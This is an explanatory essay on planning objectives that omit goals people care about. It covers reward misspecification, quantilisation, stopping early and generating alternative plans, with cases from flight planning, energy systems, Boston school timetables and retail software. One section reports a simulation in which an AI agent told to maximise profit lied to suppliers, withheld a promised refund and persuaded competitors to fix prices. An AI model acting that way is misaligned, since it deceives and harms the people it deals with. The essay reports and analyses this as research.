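A strong correlation between a measure and what people want gives little protection either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. The reward for each output is weighted 60% on how acceptable it really is and 40% on an irrelevant score.

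| Output | How often the model produces it | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Software that maximises the reward always produces the third output, which has the highest reward, so average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Someone who checked the reward on ordinary outputs before optimisation would miss this problem, because the third output was rare then. They would conclude that the reward was a good measure, since its correlation with acceptability was about 0.88.

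### Including every goal is not enough

Adding noise as a goal in the town's model would put E on the front, because it disturbs the fewest households, but the software still might not recommend it. If the analyst counted 500 households as equal to a million, C would score 15.6 and win again.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study objectives that include every attribute people care about and always reward more of each, but trade them off at the wrong rates. They call an objective $\eta$-catastrophic if maximising it without limit brings the expected true value to $\eta$ or below, whatever search method the software uses. They prove that when every attribute has an upper and a lower limit, such an objective exists if and only if some point on the Pareto front has a true value of $\eta$ or less.

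The worst outcome a badly weighted objective can produce is the worst point on the front. In the town, that point is C, and on the website, it is a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0. An objective that included all four attributes but gave revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others would end at a true value of 10.3, compared with 14.1 for the objective that left out diversity and well-being. So a council that has listed every goal still has to get the weights roughly right.

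The result is somewhat reassuring, because optimising an objective that includes every goal at least produces a plan on the Pareto front. If every plan on the front is acceptable, no choice of weights can do serious damage.

### Possible disasters and likely ones

Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that match people's values in almost every case. In one example, software controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The software's objective has the same values for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so the software will choose the crash.

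If there is a finite list of states and people consider none of them perfect, an objective that is wrong about just one state can give the worst state the highest score, so that optimising it leads there. If states vary continuously, no test that tolerates any error can rule out such an objective, because its scores can match what people want nearly everywhere and still spike in a tiny region around the worst state.

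These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural, and note that estimating how likely such objectives are would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce.

As the number of options grows, a disaster can become unlikely while a mediocre result remains likely. Suppose the railway software overrates one setting, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Because the software always picks the setting it overrates, it effectively picks at random. The chance of a crash is then 1 in 4, and the average result is 0.5 instead of 0.9. With a thousand settings, the chance of picking the very worst would be only 1 in 1,000, but the choice would still be effectively random.

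Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim. They argue that for a sufficiently capable AI system, virtually any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe, because a safe one would need far too much information about what people want. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a safety threshold, which can be no higher than the result of acting with no knowledge at all. If $v$ is the threshold, $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal, and $p$ is the highest chance that a capable system can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, the number of bits required is at least

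$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\, v \log_2 \frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v) \log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon} \,\right]$$

This number depends on figures nobody has measured. With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, it comes to 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, but that would require an almost unimaginably small $\varepsilon$. Their formula gives only a minimum, so the true requirement could be higher.

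The main version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That assumption fits most planning poorly, because a council that dislikes a plant disturbing 300 households will also dislike one disturbing 301. A second version lets software generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern about very capable systems in unfamiliar situations, but much weaker evidence about ordinary planning software.

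### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the objective as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra true value from spending slightly more of the limited resources on it:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

On the website, each attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, which starts at 0.25 for revenue and quality and at 0.083 for diversity and well-being. The designers should include the most sensitive attributes in the objective and check again after every small step. Revenue and quality are the most sensitive at the start, so the designers' original objective was right. They should have stopped when all four attributes reached 5 and the sensitivities were equal, but they kept the same objective.

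Each step is guaranteed to improve matters only if the software doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it is wasteful, it could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

The hardest requirement is knowing the sensitivities. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that calculating them requires the true value function, and anyone who had that could use it as the objective. Neth adds that the designers would have to be able to measure every attribute, but they usually leave one out because they can't measure it.

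A less exact version is still useful. The council can ask residents what is wrong with the recommended plan and add their answers to the model. This doesn't require a formula for true value, but someone has to notice the problem in time. Because a power plant is built only once, the council has to do this before construction, when residents can't yet hear the plant.

### Stopping early

The website's designers would have had the best possible result if they had stopped when the software's score reached 10. They could not have known this from the score, which rose steadily from 4 to 14.14. Neth suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of direction, not a measurement of every attribute. Even that may be hard to get, because harm can appear years later and a community may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the website. For this to work, an AI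 system also has to let people switch it off.

A related approach limits how strongly the software optimises. In the example with three outputs, suppose training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is its reward and $k$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As $k$ increases, the average reward keeps rising, but average acceptability rises only at first, from 0.74 at $k = 0$ to 0.86 at $k = 20$, then falls to 0.55 at $k = 200$ and approaches 0.4 as $k$ increases further.

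Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that even when people can provide very little information about what they want, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than acting without any information. The proof requires that the best uninformed choices sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't show what the right strength is, so developers would have to find it by measuring acceptability directly, at least on a sample.

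Stopping early does little for the town. It makes sense for software that moves gradually away from a tolerable starting point, but an exact solver doesn't start with the present energy supply and slowly make it noisier. If an analyst interrupts the solver, it returns a plan that may cost or emit more than necessary, and there is no particular reason to expect that plan to be quiet.

### Leaving everything else alone

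Software can also pursue its objective while holding the omitted attributes fixed. On the website, diversity and well-being would each stay at 6 while revenue and quality each rose to 3.74, bringing true value to 19.48, nearly the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this rule any gain in the objective is also a gain in true value, provided the objective correctly reflects the value of the included attributes when the others are fixed.

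But to hold an attribute steady, the software must be able to detect changes in it. The town's engineers can add a rule that no plan may disturb more households than the present plant does only if someone has already thought of noise, and then noise is no longer an omitted goal. Researchers have therefore tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world instead of listing what it must not change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

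Holding every attribute outside the objective constant can also be a bad idea. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the objective. To keep the height constant, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree. A rule that attributes may rise but not fall would let the tree grow, but somebody would have to know which direction is better.

### Choosing at random among good options

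In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation as an alternative to always taking the option with the highest score. The software starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, for example the top 10%.

Taylor proved a limit on the hidden harm, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Choosing from the top 10% makes any particular action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the harm from following the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times:

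$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm under the base distribution}$$

*When to use quantilization* explains that the original setting assumes anything left out of the score can only be a harm. The number of households disturbed fits this assumption.

With the three outputs in the earlier example, always choosing the highest reward gives an acceptability of 0.4. Choosing from the top 10% gives 0.80, because the third output makes up only 2 of those 10 percentage points and the first makes up the other 8. Choosing from the top half gives 0.88, but choosing from only the top 2% gives 0.4 again. Whoever sets $q$ therefore has to set it well above the share of options that score highly by mistake, without knowing how large that share is.

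*Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. An agent that picks at random among the states that appear good has an average loss close to zero, as long as few states are corrupted. Picking at random helps when the errors are in the states a maximiser would seek out, but not when they are scattered by chance.

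According to MIRI's own summary, quantilisation works badly in repeated games and depends strongly on the base distribution. Small risks can add up over many decisions. If the base distribution gives a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action, choosing from the top 1% could raise that to one in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions would be about 63%.

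The town has only one decision to make, but choosing at random from the top-ranked plans does little to bring back plan E. Suppose each of the four affordable plans is equally likely in the base distribution, and the software ranks them by cost plus emissions. The top half is C and A, whose average true total is 20.5, which is better than C's 21 but worse than the 20.05 expected from picking any of the four at random. E ranks last, so it can be chosen only if the software draws from the whole list. Recovering it takes a method that deliberately looks for plans unlike the recommended one.

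A better base distribution might help more. If it consisted of plans that other towns had built, it would probably contain few plants that disturb hundreds of households, because residents would have objected. Quiet would then influence the choice even though nobody had written it into the model. The council would be relying on those residents having had similar concerns, and on their towns having listened.

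## Cases where recommendations missed what people cared about

Suppose the town's software recommends plan C and the residents reject it. They may object to the noise, which the model leaves out. They may also think the engineers' figures are wrong, or resent not being consulted. Some may stand to lose an advantage, such as living far from the present plant, and others may distrust any plan that comes from a computer. Any of these five reasons could lead to the same protest, so the protest alone can't show which explanation is right.

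Other facts can help explain why people object to a plan. If the figures are the problem, correcting them should end the dispute. If the process is the problem, people should accept the same plan once they have had a say. If people are defending an advantage, the objectors should be those who stand to lose it. If they distrust computers, they should stop objecting when they don't know where the plan came from. If the model left out a goal, adding it should produce a plan that the same people prefer. Most real cases include some of these facts, but few include them all.

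### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

A planning tool is brittle if it gives poor advice in situations its designers did not foresee or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They found that seeing a recommendation early can change how people assess a problem, and that a poor recommendation can lead them to a poor decision.

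*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a study in which 30 pilots each had to reroute four simulated flights around storms. Ten could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer immediately displayed a route with no forecast turbulence or rain.

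The model's objective was therefore a short route, and its constraints limited the weather along it, but nothing in it represented the chance that the forecast was wrong. This mattered a great deal on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, where the computer recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The forecast showed a clear gap, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. Relaxing the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain made the advice safer, because the computer then switched to a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

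| What the pilot could use (10 pilots each) | Flight 1: took the computer's route, close to the storm | Flight 2: took the faster northern route | Flight 3: took the risky eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Computer routes on request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Computer route shown at once | 9 | 10 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That was four pilots instead of one, and two groups of ten would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. The first flight is stronger evidence that the tool changed people's choices, because nine pilots in each computer-aided group took the computer's route and only two of those who sketched did. Six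 of the sketchers stayed further from the storm, and several said aloud that it might move. But all the routes that pilots chose on that flight were reasonable, so the result shows that the tool influenced their choices, not that it caused harm.

On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's route immediately also worked out a route on another side of the storms. One of them sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over the last third. He then returned to the computer's eastern route without considering what might go wrong there. In an interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route. Another pilot, who had only been able to sketch, also chose the eastern route, one leg at a time, and later said the western one was better.

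These interviews are good evidence that the recommendation missed something the pilots cared about. The limits on turbulence and rain represented part of safety, so it was not strictly an omitted goal. However, these limits were a proxy that worked only if the forecast was right. Bad data is a partial explanation, since the advice would have been sound with a perfect forecast, but the pilots knew that nobody could supply one. The designers could have required a margin for error, as the town can with its emissions cap. Layton and colleagues admit that they failed to predict that uncertainty would affect the pilots' choices on the first flight.

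The second flight shows how the tool could help pilots. Four of the ten sketchers flew south of the storm, into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had never looked at the wind map. *Weasel*, a study of a military planning tool by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, likewise summarises the 1997 results as showing that the planner helped people find more fuel-efficient routes on average but sometimes led them to needlessly risky ones. The harm seemed smaller when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's answer.

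On the fourth flight, the computer recommended a route north of an isolated storm that was drifting north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots went south instead, which took 3 minutes longer and burned about 2% more fuel. These pilots may have put a higher value on safety, or they may have had the same values as the others but expected the storm to move differently. Layton and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies whenever someone rejects a recommendation without recording why.

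### Britain's electricity from 1990 to 2014

A country's choices can also differ from what a model would have recommended. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, modelled the United Kingdom's electricity supply to find which power stations would have met demand most cheaply between 1990 and 2014. The model minimised only the direct cost of building, fuelling and running the system. It had no limits on greenhouse gases and left out indirect costs such as the health effects of air pollution and the long-term storage of nuclear waste.

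The cheapest solution had more new coal and nuclear power stations than Britain built, and fewer gas-fired ones. In reality, companies rushed to build gas plants in the early 1990s, and the share of renewables grew from about 2005. Trutnevyte used the same prices to calculate the cost of the cheapest system and the real one.

| Discount rate | Extra cost of the real system, best estimates | Range when the data vary |
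|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 12% | 9–17% |

The discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it is delayed. A government appraisal might use 3.5%, and British energy studies in the 1990s used 8%. The often-quoted range of 9% to 23% combines the two rows of the last column.

It is tempting to read this gap as the price that Britain paid for its other goals. But some gap was almost inevitable, because the model's solution is by definition the cheapest that meets its constraints. If the real system also meets them, then

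$$\text{gap} = \frac{C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{cheapest}}}{C_{\text{cheapest}}} \ge 0$$

whatever the people who built it were trying to achieve. The gap is zero only if they made no costly mistakes, had no bad luck and wanted nothing but low costs.

The model also had perfect foresight. Its choices for 1990 already took into account the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the 2008 financial crisis. This alone can create a large gap. Suppose a town that cares only about cost can build a wind farm for 10 million, or a gas plant that will cost 8 million in total if gas stays cheap and 14 million if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the gas plant costs 11 million on average, so the town sensibly builds the wind farm. If gas then stays cheap, the town turns out to have spent 25% more than the minimum, even though its only goal was to save money.

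Errors in the data are a weaker explanation. Trutnevyte ran the model 500 times at each discount rate with randomly varied costs, demand and technical figures, and the gap over the full period never disappeared. This rules out errors within the ranges she tried, but not errors in the structure of the model. For example, the model left out the transmission grid, so if the cheapest solution would have needed expensive new power lines, the true minimum cost was higher and the gap smaller. She expects a more detailed model to give a similar result, because most of the deviation came from the choice of gas over coal and nuclear.

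The timing of the extra cost doesn't settle the question either. The real system was only 5% more expensive by 2004, and most of the gap opened over the next decade. Climate policy was growing stronger in those years, which suggests another goal, but demand was also falling in a way that only the model's plan had accounted for. And because the model minimised total cost over all 25 years, its plan could include higher early spending to reduce later costs.

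The evidence for other goals comes from the historical record. Trutnevyte quotes a history by Pearson and Watson, who write that regional electricity companies signed contracts for gas power to limit the market power of the dominant generators. The regulator wanted new competitors and let the companies pass the cost on to customers, despite evidence that gas could be more expensive than the plants it replaced. Competition was therefore a goal that people acted on and paid for, but the model did not include it. The regional companies also acted out of self-interest, since they owned shares in the new gas plants.

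Trutnevyte concludes that Britain departed from the cheapest path deliberately. This is convincing for competition and climate policy. But nobody has worked out how much of the 9% to 23% extra cost came from pursuing those goals and how much is visible only in hindsight, so we can't say how much Britain's other goals cost.

### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, both the objectives and the argument about them were public. Each of the city's school buses serves several schools in turn, so the schools can't all start at the same time unless the city buys more buses. Many teenagers started school early, although medical research suggests that this harms their sleep and health. In 2017 the school district worked with three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who later described the method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and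 Martin, 2019).

The researchers treated the timetable as a problem with several objectives, including the cost of the buses. The school committee's priorities were later starts for secondary schools, fewer young children finishing late in the afternoon, and suitable times for pupils with special needs. The committee unanimously approved a reform based on these priorities in December 2017. The resulting timetable did much better on them. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, and the share of primary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen by about half.

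However, most schools would have had to change their times, and many primary schools would have started at around 7:15 or 7:30 and finished early in the afternoon. Parents protested that they would have to rearrange their jobs and pay for childcare. The district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

A plausible explanation is that the committee's priorities did not include keeping changes small, although families had built their working days around the existing times. A two-hour change disrupts a family much more than a ten-minute one, but judging a timetable only by its final start times ignores that difference. The district could have tested this explanation by limiting how far each school's times could move and showing parents the result, but it withdrew its plan without doing so. Such a timetable would have left more teenagers with early starts or required more buses.

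The process probably made things worse. The district had surveyed families and staff about start times in general, but parents learned how the reform would affect their own school only after the timetable was complete. Parents who were asked whether teenagers should start later had no way of knowing from that question that their six-year-old would start at 7:15.

Some families were also defending an advantage. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article with Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which argued that the algorithm had only done what officials asked. After meeting two of the researchers, Ito wrote in *Wired* in 2018 that the old timetable had favoured richer and whiter families, and that the new one would have shared out the convenient times more evenly. But defending an advantage can't account for all the opposition.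 Critics also pointed out that an early finish would hit parents in low-paid jobs hardest, because they often can't change their shifts.

Distrust of algorithms seems to be the least important explanation. People could blame "the algorithm", but a committee that drew up the same timetable by hand would have faced the same complaints about childcare.

The researchers defend their method on the grounds that it lets a district see its trade-offs and choose among them. Boston had not reformed its start times for 30 years. Officials could keep wanting later starts for teenagers, early finishes for young children and a small bus budget as long as nobody worked out how much each goal would limit the others. The timetable showed these trade-offs school by school. This is a fair reason to use the model, but it does little to defend the recommendation, because a district can explore trade-offs without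 announcing a single timetable to every family in the city.

The same researchers also developed software for planning Boston's bus routes. It let the city run 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year, with no loss of service according to their paper. This result attracted far less attention and no comparable protests. Journalists and researchers have more reason to write about a timetable that a city withdrew than about buses that arrive as usual, so well-known cases are poor evidence of how often recommendations fail.

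### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in treatment

Distrust of machines could explain most of these disputes. A study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto largely ruled this out, because the doctors did not know which treatment plans came from a machine. McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*, trained a system on past treatments to produce new plans. For each patient, a doctor compared the system's plan with a human planner's. In the first phase, the patients had already been treated, so the choice had no consequences. In the second, the patient received whichever plan the doctor chose.

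| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Machine's plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen over the human's | 83% | 61% |

The fall of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, but its size is very uncertain because each phase had only 50 patients. If the choices were independent, the true fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 points. Doctors still chose the machine's plan more often than the human's in real treatment, and the system cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47, so it would be misleading to say that the machine failed.

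The results still changed when the choice became real. Doctors may have looked more carefully, or given more weight to small risks that they had overlooked in the simulation. If the system's objective left out those risks, the omission would produce this pattern. But the percentages don't show what the doctors were looking at. The two phases also took place at different times with different patients, and the human planners could have improved in between. Even when the source of a plan is hidden, an experienced doctor might recognise a machine's style.

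The result weakens the evidence from experiments in which students choose imaginary plans. If the doctors' choices in simulation overstated what they would accept for a real patient, the students' choices may also overstate what they would accept in practice. A town that wants to know whether residents would accept a plan should ask about one it might build.

### Staff who overrule the software

Businesses produce much larger records of rejected recommendations. Software recommends what shop managers should order and which box warehouse workers should use, and they often do something else. Each override could mean that the person knew something the software wasn't given, or it could be a mistake.

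Whether an override improves performance depends on what counts as performance. If the town's council overrules the software and builds plan E instead of plan C, plan E does worse on the sum of cost and emissions but better on the total that includes noise. A lower score from the software is therefore not enough to tell whether the council was careless or had listened to its residents.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store at one supermarket chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. A single changed order could reflect habit or stubbornness, but across thousands of orders, the changes depended on things like the size of the delivery case and the space on the shelf. This pattern makes sense if managers were trying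 to spread out the work of unpacking and shelving, a cost that the software left out.

The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and used them to adjust the software's orders. It balanced the workload better than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. This is close to adding the missing goal and checking whether the recommendation improves, so an omitted goal is the best explanation here. However, the managers' own convenience is hard to tell apart from the company's interest in an even workload.

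In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied packing at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software chose the box for each order to minimise wasted space. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down overall. In some cases, workers had better information than the software. For example, a worker can see that a coat will fold into a smaller box, while the software has only the coat's dimensions. In others, the prescribed arrangement was too fiddly to carry out, so the worker took a larger box.

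The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than ordering workers to obey. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing them took 4.5% less time. The original software had minimised wasted space without accounting for workers' effort, which left out a goal the company itself cared about. The workers' overrides helped to reveal this omission.

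Sometimes a tool's recommendations are better than the changes people make to them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a tool that recommended which products to stock. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Because the company wanted profit, an omitted goal is unlikely to explain most of that loss. The overrides reduced profits on established products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. For the growing products, the tool had little history to learn from, and merchants may have known more about the market.

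People may also override a recommendation because they distrust the algorithm. In laboratory experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. An analyst who treated every such override as evidence of a missing goal would add goals that nobody has.

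The pattern of overrides is more useful than their number for spotting a missing goal. A missing goal is unlikely if people override the software at random, or mainly after it has made a visible mistake. But if they override it for the same kind of product or on the same day of the week, somebody should ask them why. The reasons would be much easier to find if the software recorded one with each override, though this would take a few seconds of the worker's time.

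### An agent told to make money

People can give a language-model agent its objective in one sentence, which makes it easy to leave things out. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end.

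In February 2026, Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since had several successors. Andon Labs told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous best model. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, because every dollar counted. It lied to suppliers to get better prices, and in a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

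The score did not reward honesty, so each unpaid refund raised it slightly. This resembles the theoretical result that optimisation sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out. It differs from the cases in which agents broke a rule they had been given, because these instructions did not require honesty. But there are other possible explanations. "Do whatever it takes" is closer to permitting dishonesty than to not mentioning it, and a model could reasonably read it as an invitation to play a ruthless character. Andon Labs also noticed signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. If so, it may have treated the simulated customers as part of a game.

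An experiment in a real shop had the opposite problem. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop lost money. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a single target doesn't make every agent ruthless. Some agents pursue it badly and may be too eager to please the people they talk to.

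A simulation can show that a particular model, given certain instructions, is capable of cheating customers for money. Researchers can also rerun it with one sentence changed, which a city can't do with its school timetable. If the lies stopped when "do whatever it takes" was removed from the instructions, that wording would be the better explanation. If they stopped only when honesty was added to the score, its earlier omission would be the better explanation. A simulation can't show how often the model would cheat real customers, who might complain, sue or buy elsewhere.

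## Generating different plans that are nearly as good

Boston's school district showed parents one finished timetable, so they could only accept it or protest. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) gives people several plans to compare. Each plan meets the stated limits and costs only a little more than the cheapest one, but the plans differ as much as possible in what gets built. People may then recognise a plan that suits them for reasons the model leaves out.

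E. D. Brill introduced the idea in 1979 in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. His concern, as *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, was that citizens may disagree about public goals and how to reach them, so planners need new ways of using optimisation. In 1982 Brill, Chang and Hopkins published a method called Hop, Skip and Jump. They applied it to land use, where the decision variables were the acreages for each use in each region. Most applications today are in energy planning.

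### Hop, Skip and Jump

The software first solves the ordinary problem and finds the lowest possible cost, $f^*$. It then turns cost into a constraint, so that a plan may cost up to a fraction $s$ more than the minimum. This margin is the slack, and a feasible plan within it is near-optimal. Among these plans, the software looks for the one least like those it has already found:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le (1+s)\, f^*, \quad x \text{ feasible}$$

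Here $x_i$ is the amount of item $i$ that a plan builds, and $w_i$ is a penalty for building it. All penalties start at zero. After each plan, the software adds 1 to the penalty on every item the plan uses, so the next plan tends to use other items. The analyst decides how many times to repeat this.

Suppose the town's council minimises cost with emissions capped at 8 kilotonnes. Plan A emits too much and plan D is over budget, so the cheapest plan is B at 10 million. A slack of 10% allows any cost up to 11 million, so plan E also qualifies. The Pareto front excludes E because B dominates it on cost and emissions, but MGA doesn't test for dominance, so E only has to meet the limits and stay within the slack.

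The software measures how different two plans are by comparing what each would build. Suppose E is the same as B except that the gas plant stands outside the town. The hot water travels further and loses some heat on the way, so E costs and emits slightly more, but its noise disturbs 10 households instead of 150. The table gives each item's capacity in megawatts. It includes plan C, which qualifies if the council raises the slack to 20%.

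| Plan | Gas plant by the river | Gas plant outside town | Solar panels | Heat pumps | Penalty score after B | Penalty score after B and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

B uses the riverside plant and solar panels, so each of those gets a penalty of 1. E then has the lowest score and becomes the second plan. E uses the plant outside town and solar panels, so the penalty on each rises by 1. C then has the lowest score and becomes the third plan.

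The software has no information about noise. It picked E because E uses a different site, and the next plan it found, C, is the noisiest of the three. A person still has to look at the plans, notice that E would be quiet, and decide that this matters.

E also reappears only because of the cap the council chose. A cap of 7.9 kilotonnes would make E infeasible. With no cap, A would be the cheapest plan, and E would need a slack of 83% to reappear.

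### Plans that the search misses

The penalties can fail to produce anything new. Van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, shows why with a small problem. The task is to minimise $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 1$ and $3x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. The best solution sets both variables to 0.25, for a total of 0.5. With 10% slack, the total can rise to 0.55 and each variable can lie anywhere from 0.225 to 0.325. A small slack can therefore allow much larger changes in the plan, here up to 30%.

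Hop, Skip and Jump finds none of these alternatives. Both variables are in use, so both get a penalty of 1, and the software minimises $x_1 + x_2$ again and returns the same plan. Analysts can avoid this by minimising or maximising one variable at a time, or by drawing the penalties at random. Minimising $x_1$ alone gives a new plan, with $x_1 = 0.225$ and $x_2 = 0.325$.

It also matters which earlier plans the penalties take into account. In the version that van de Laar describes, they depend only on the latest plan, so in the town example the software would go from B to E and then straight back to B, whose score would be only 2.

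Large models have too many near-optimal plans for any search to find them all. Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2023), in *What is redundant and what is not?*, tested four ways of setting penalties on a model of Europe's power system with 97 locations. Each produced 210 plans within 10% of the lowest cost. The researchers then imagined people who wanted no bioenergy and a wider spread of onshore wind farms, with the most crowded region's share at least 20% lower than in the cheapest plan.

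Two of the four searches found plans that met both wishes. Of the two that didn't, one used fixed penalties like those in Hop, Skip and Jump. The other penalised items according to how far they had moved from their average in earlier plans. It was among the best at varying the overall mix of technologies, but it produced few plans that kept the same mix and put the technologies in different places. When Lombardi and colleagues made the searches push less hard towards extreme plans, none of the four found a plan that met both wishes. So a plan that suits somebody may exist even if MGA doesn't find it.

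An analyst who already knows about these two wishes can add them as constraints and solve for a plan that meets them. MGA is for wishes that nobody has stated, but the analyst still has to guess what kind of difference will matter. If the town's software compared plans only by the total capacity of their gas plants, it would treat B and E as the same plan.

### The 1990 experiment

A set of alternative plans is useful only if it helps people choose. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, tested this with an airline scheduling problem. They compared showing people a few different plans with showing them a set of similar ones, like those an analyst gets by changing the input figures slightly and rerunning the model. Their evidence supported the assumption that people working with a computer perform better when they see a few different plans. The paper's abstract doesn't give the size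 of this effect.

Simple probability gives a reason to expect such a result. Suppose any one plan has a 25% chance of satisfying a goal that the model omits. Four nearly identical plans will all satisfy it or all fail, so the chance that at least one satisfies it is still about 25%. If the plans differ enough for their outcomes to be independent, that chance rises to $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. The council also has to recognise the suitable plan, which is easier when there are only a few to compare.

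An airline exercise is weak evidence about public planning, because people who barely know a problem may need different help from residents who have lived with a power plant for years. Vågerö and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely shown MGA plans to the people affected by them, and they took their own plans to an Arctic settlement.

### Sliders in Longyearbyen

Longyearbyen, on Svalbard, is about 950 kilometres from the Norwegian mainland, too remote for a power cable. It recently switched from coal to diesel and is planning a cleaner supply. In March 2024 Vågerö and colleagues asked 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design that supply. They approached people in the grocery store, two cafés, the library and the university centre, and most sessions took 5 to 20 minutes.

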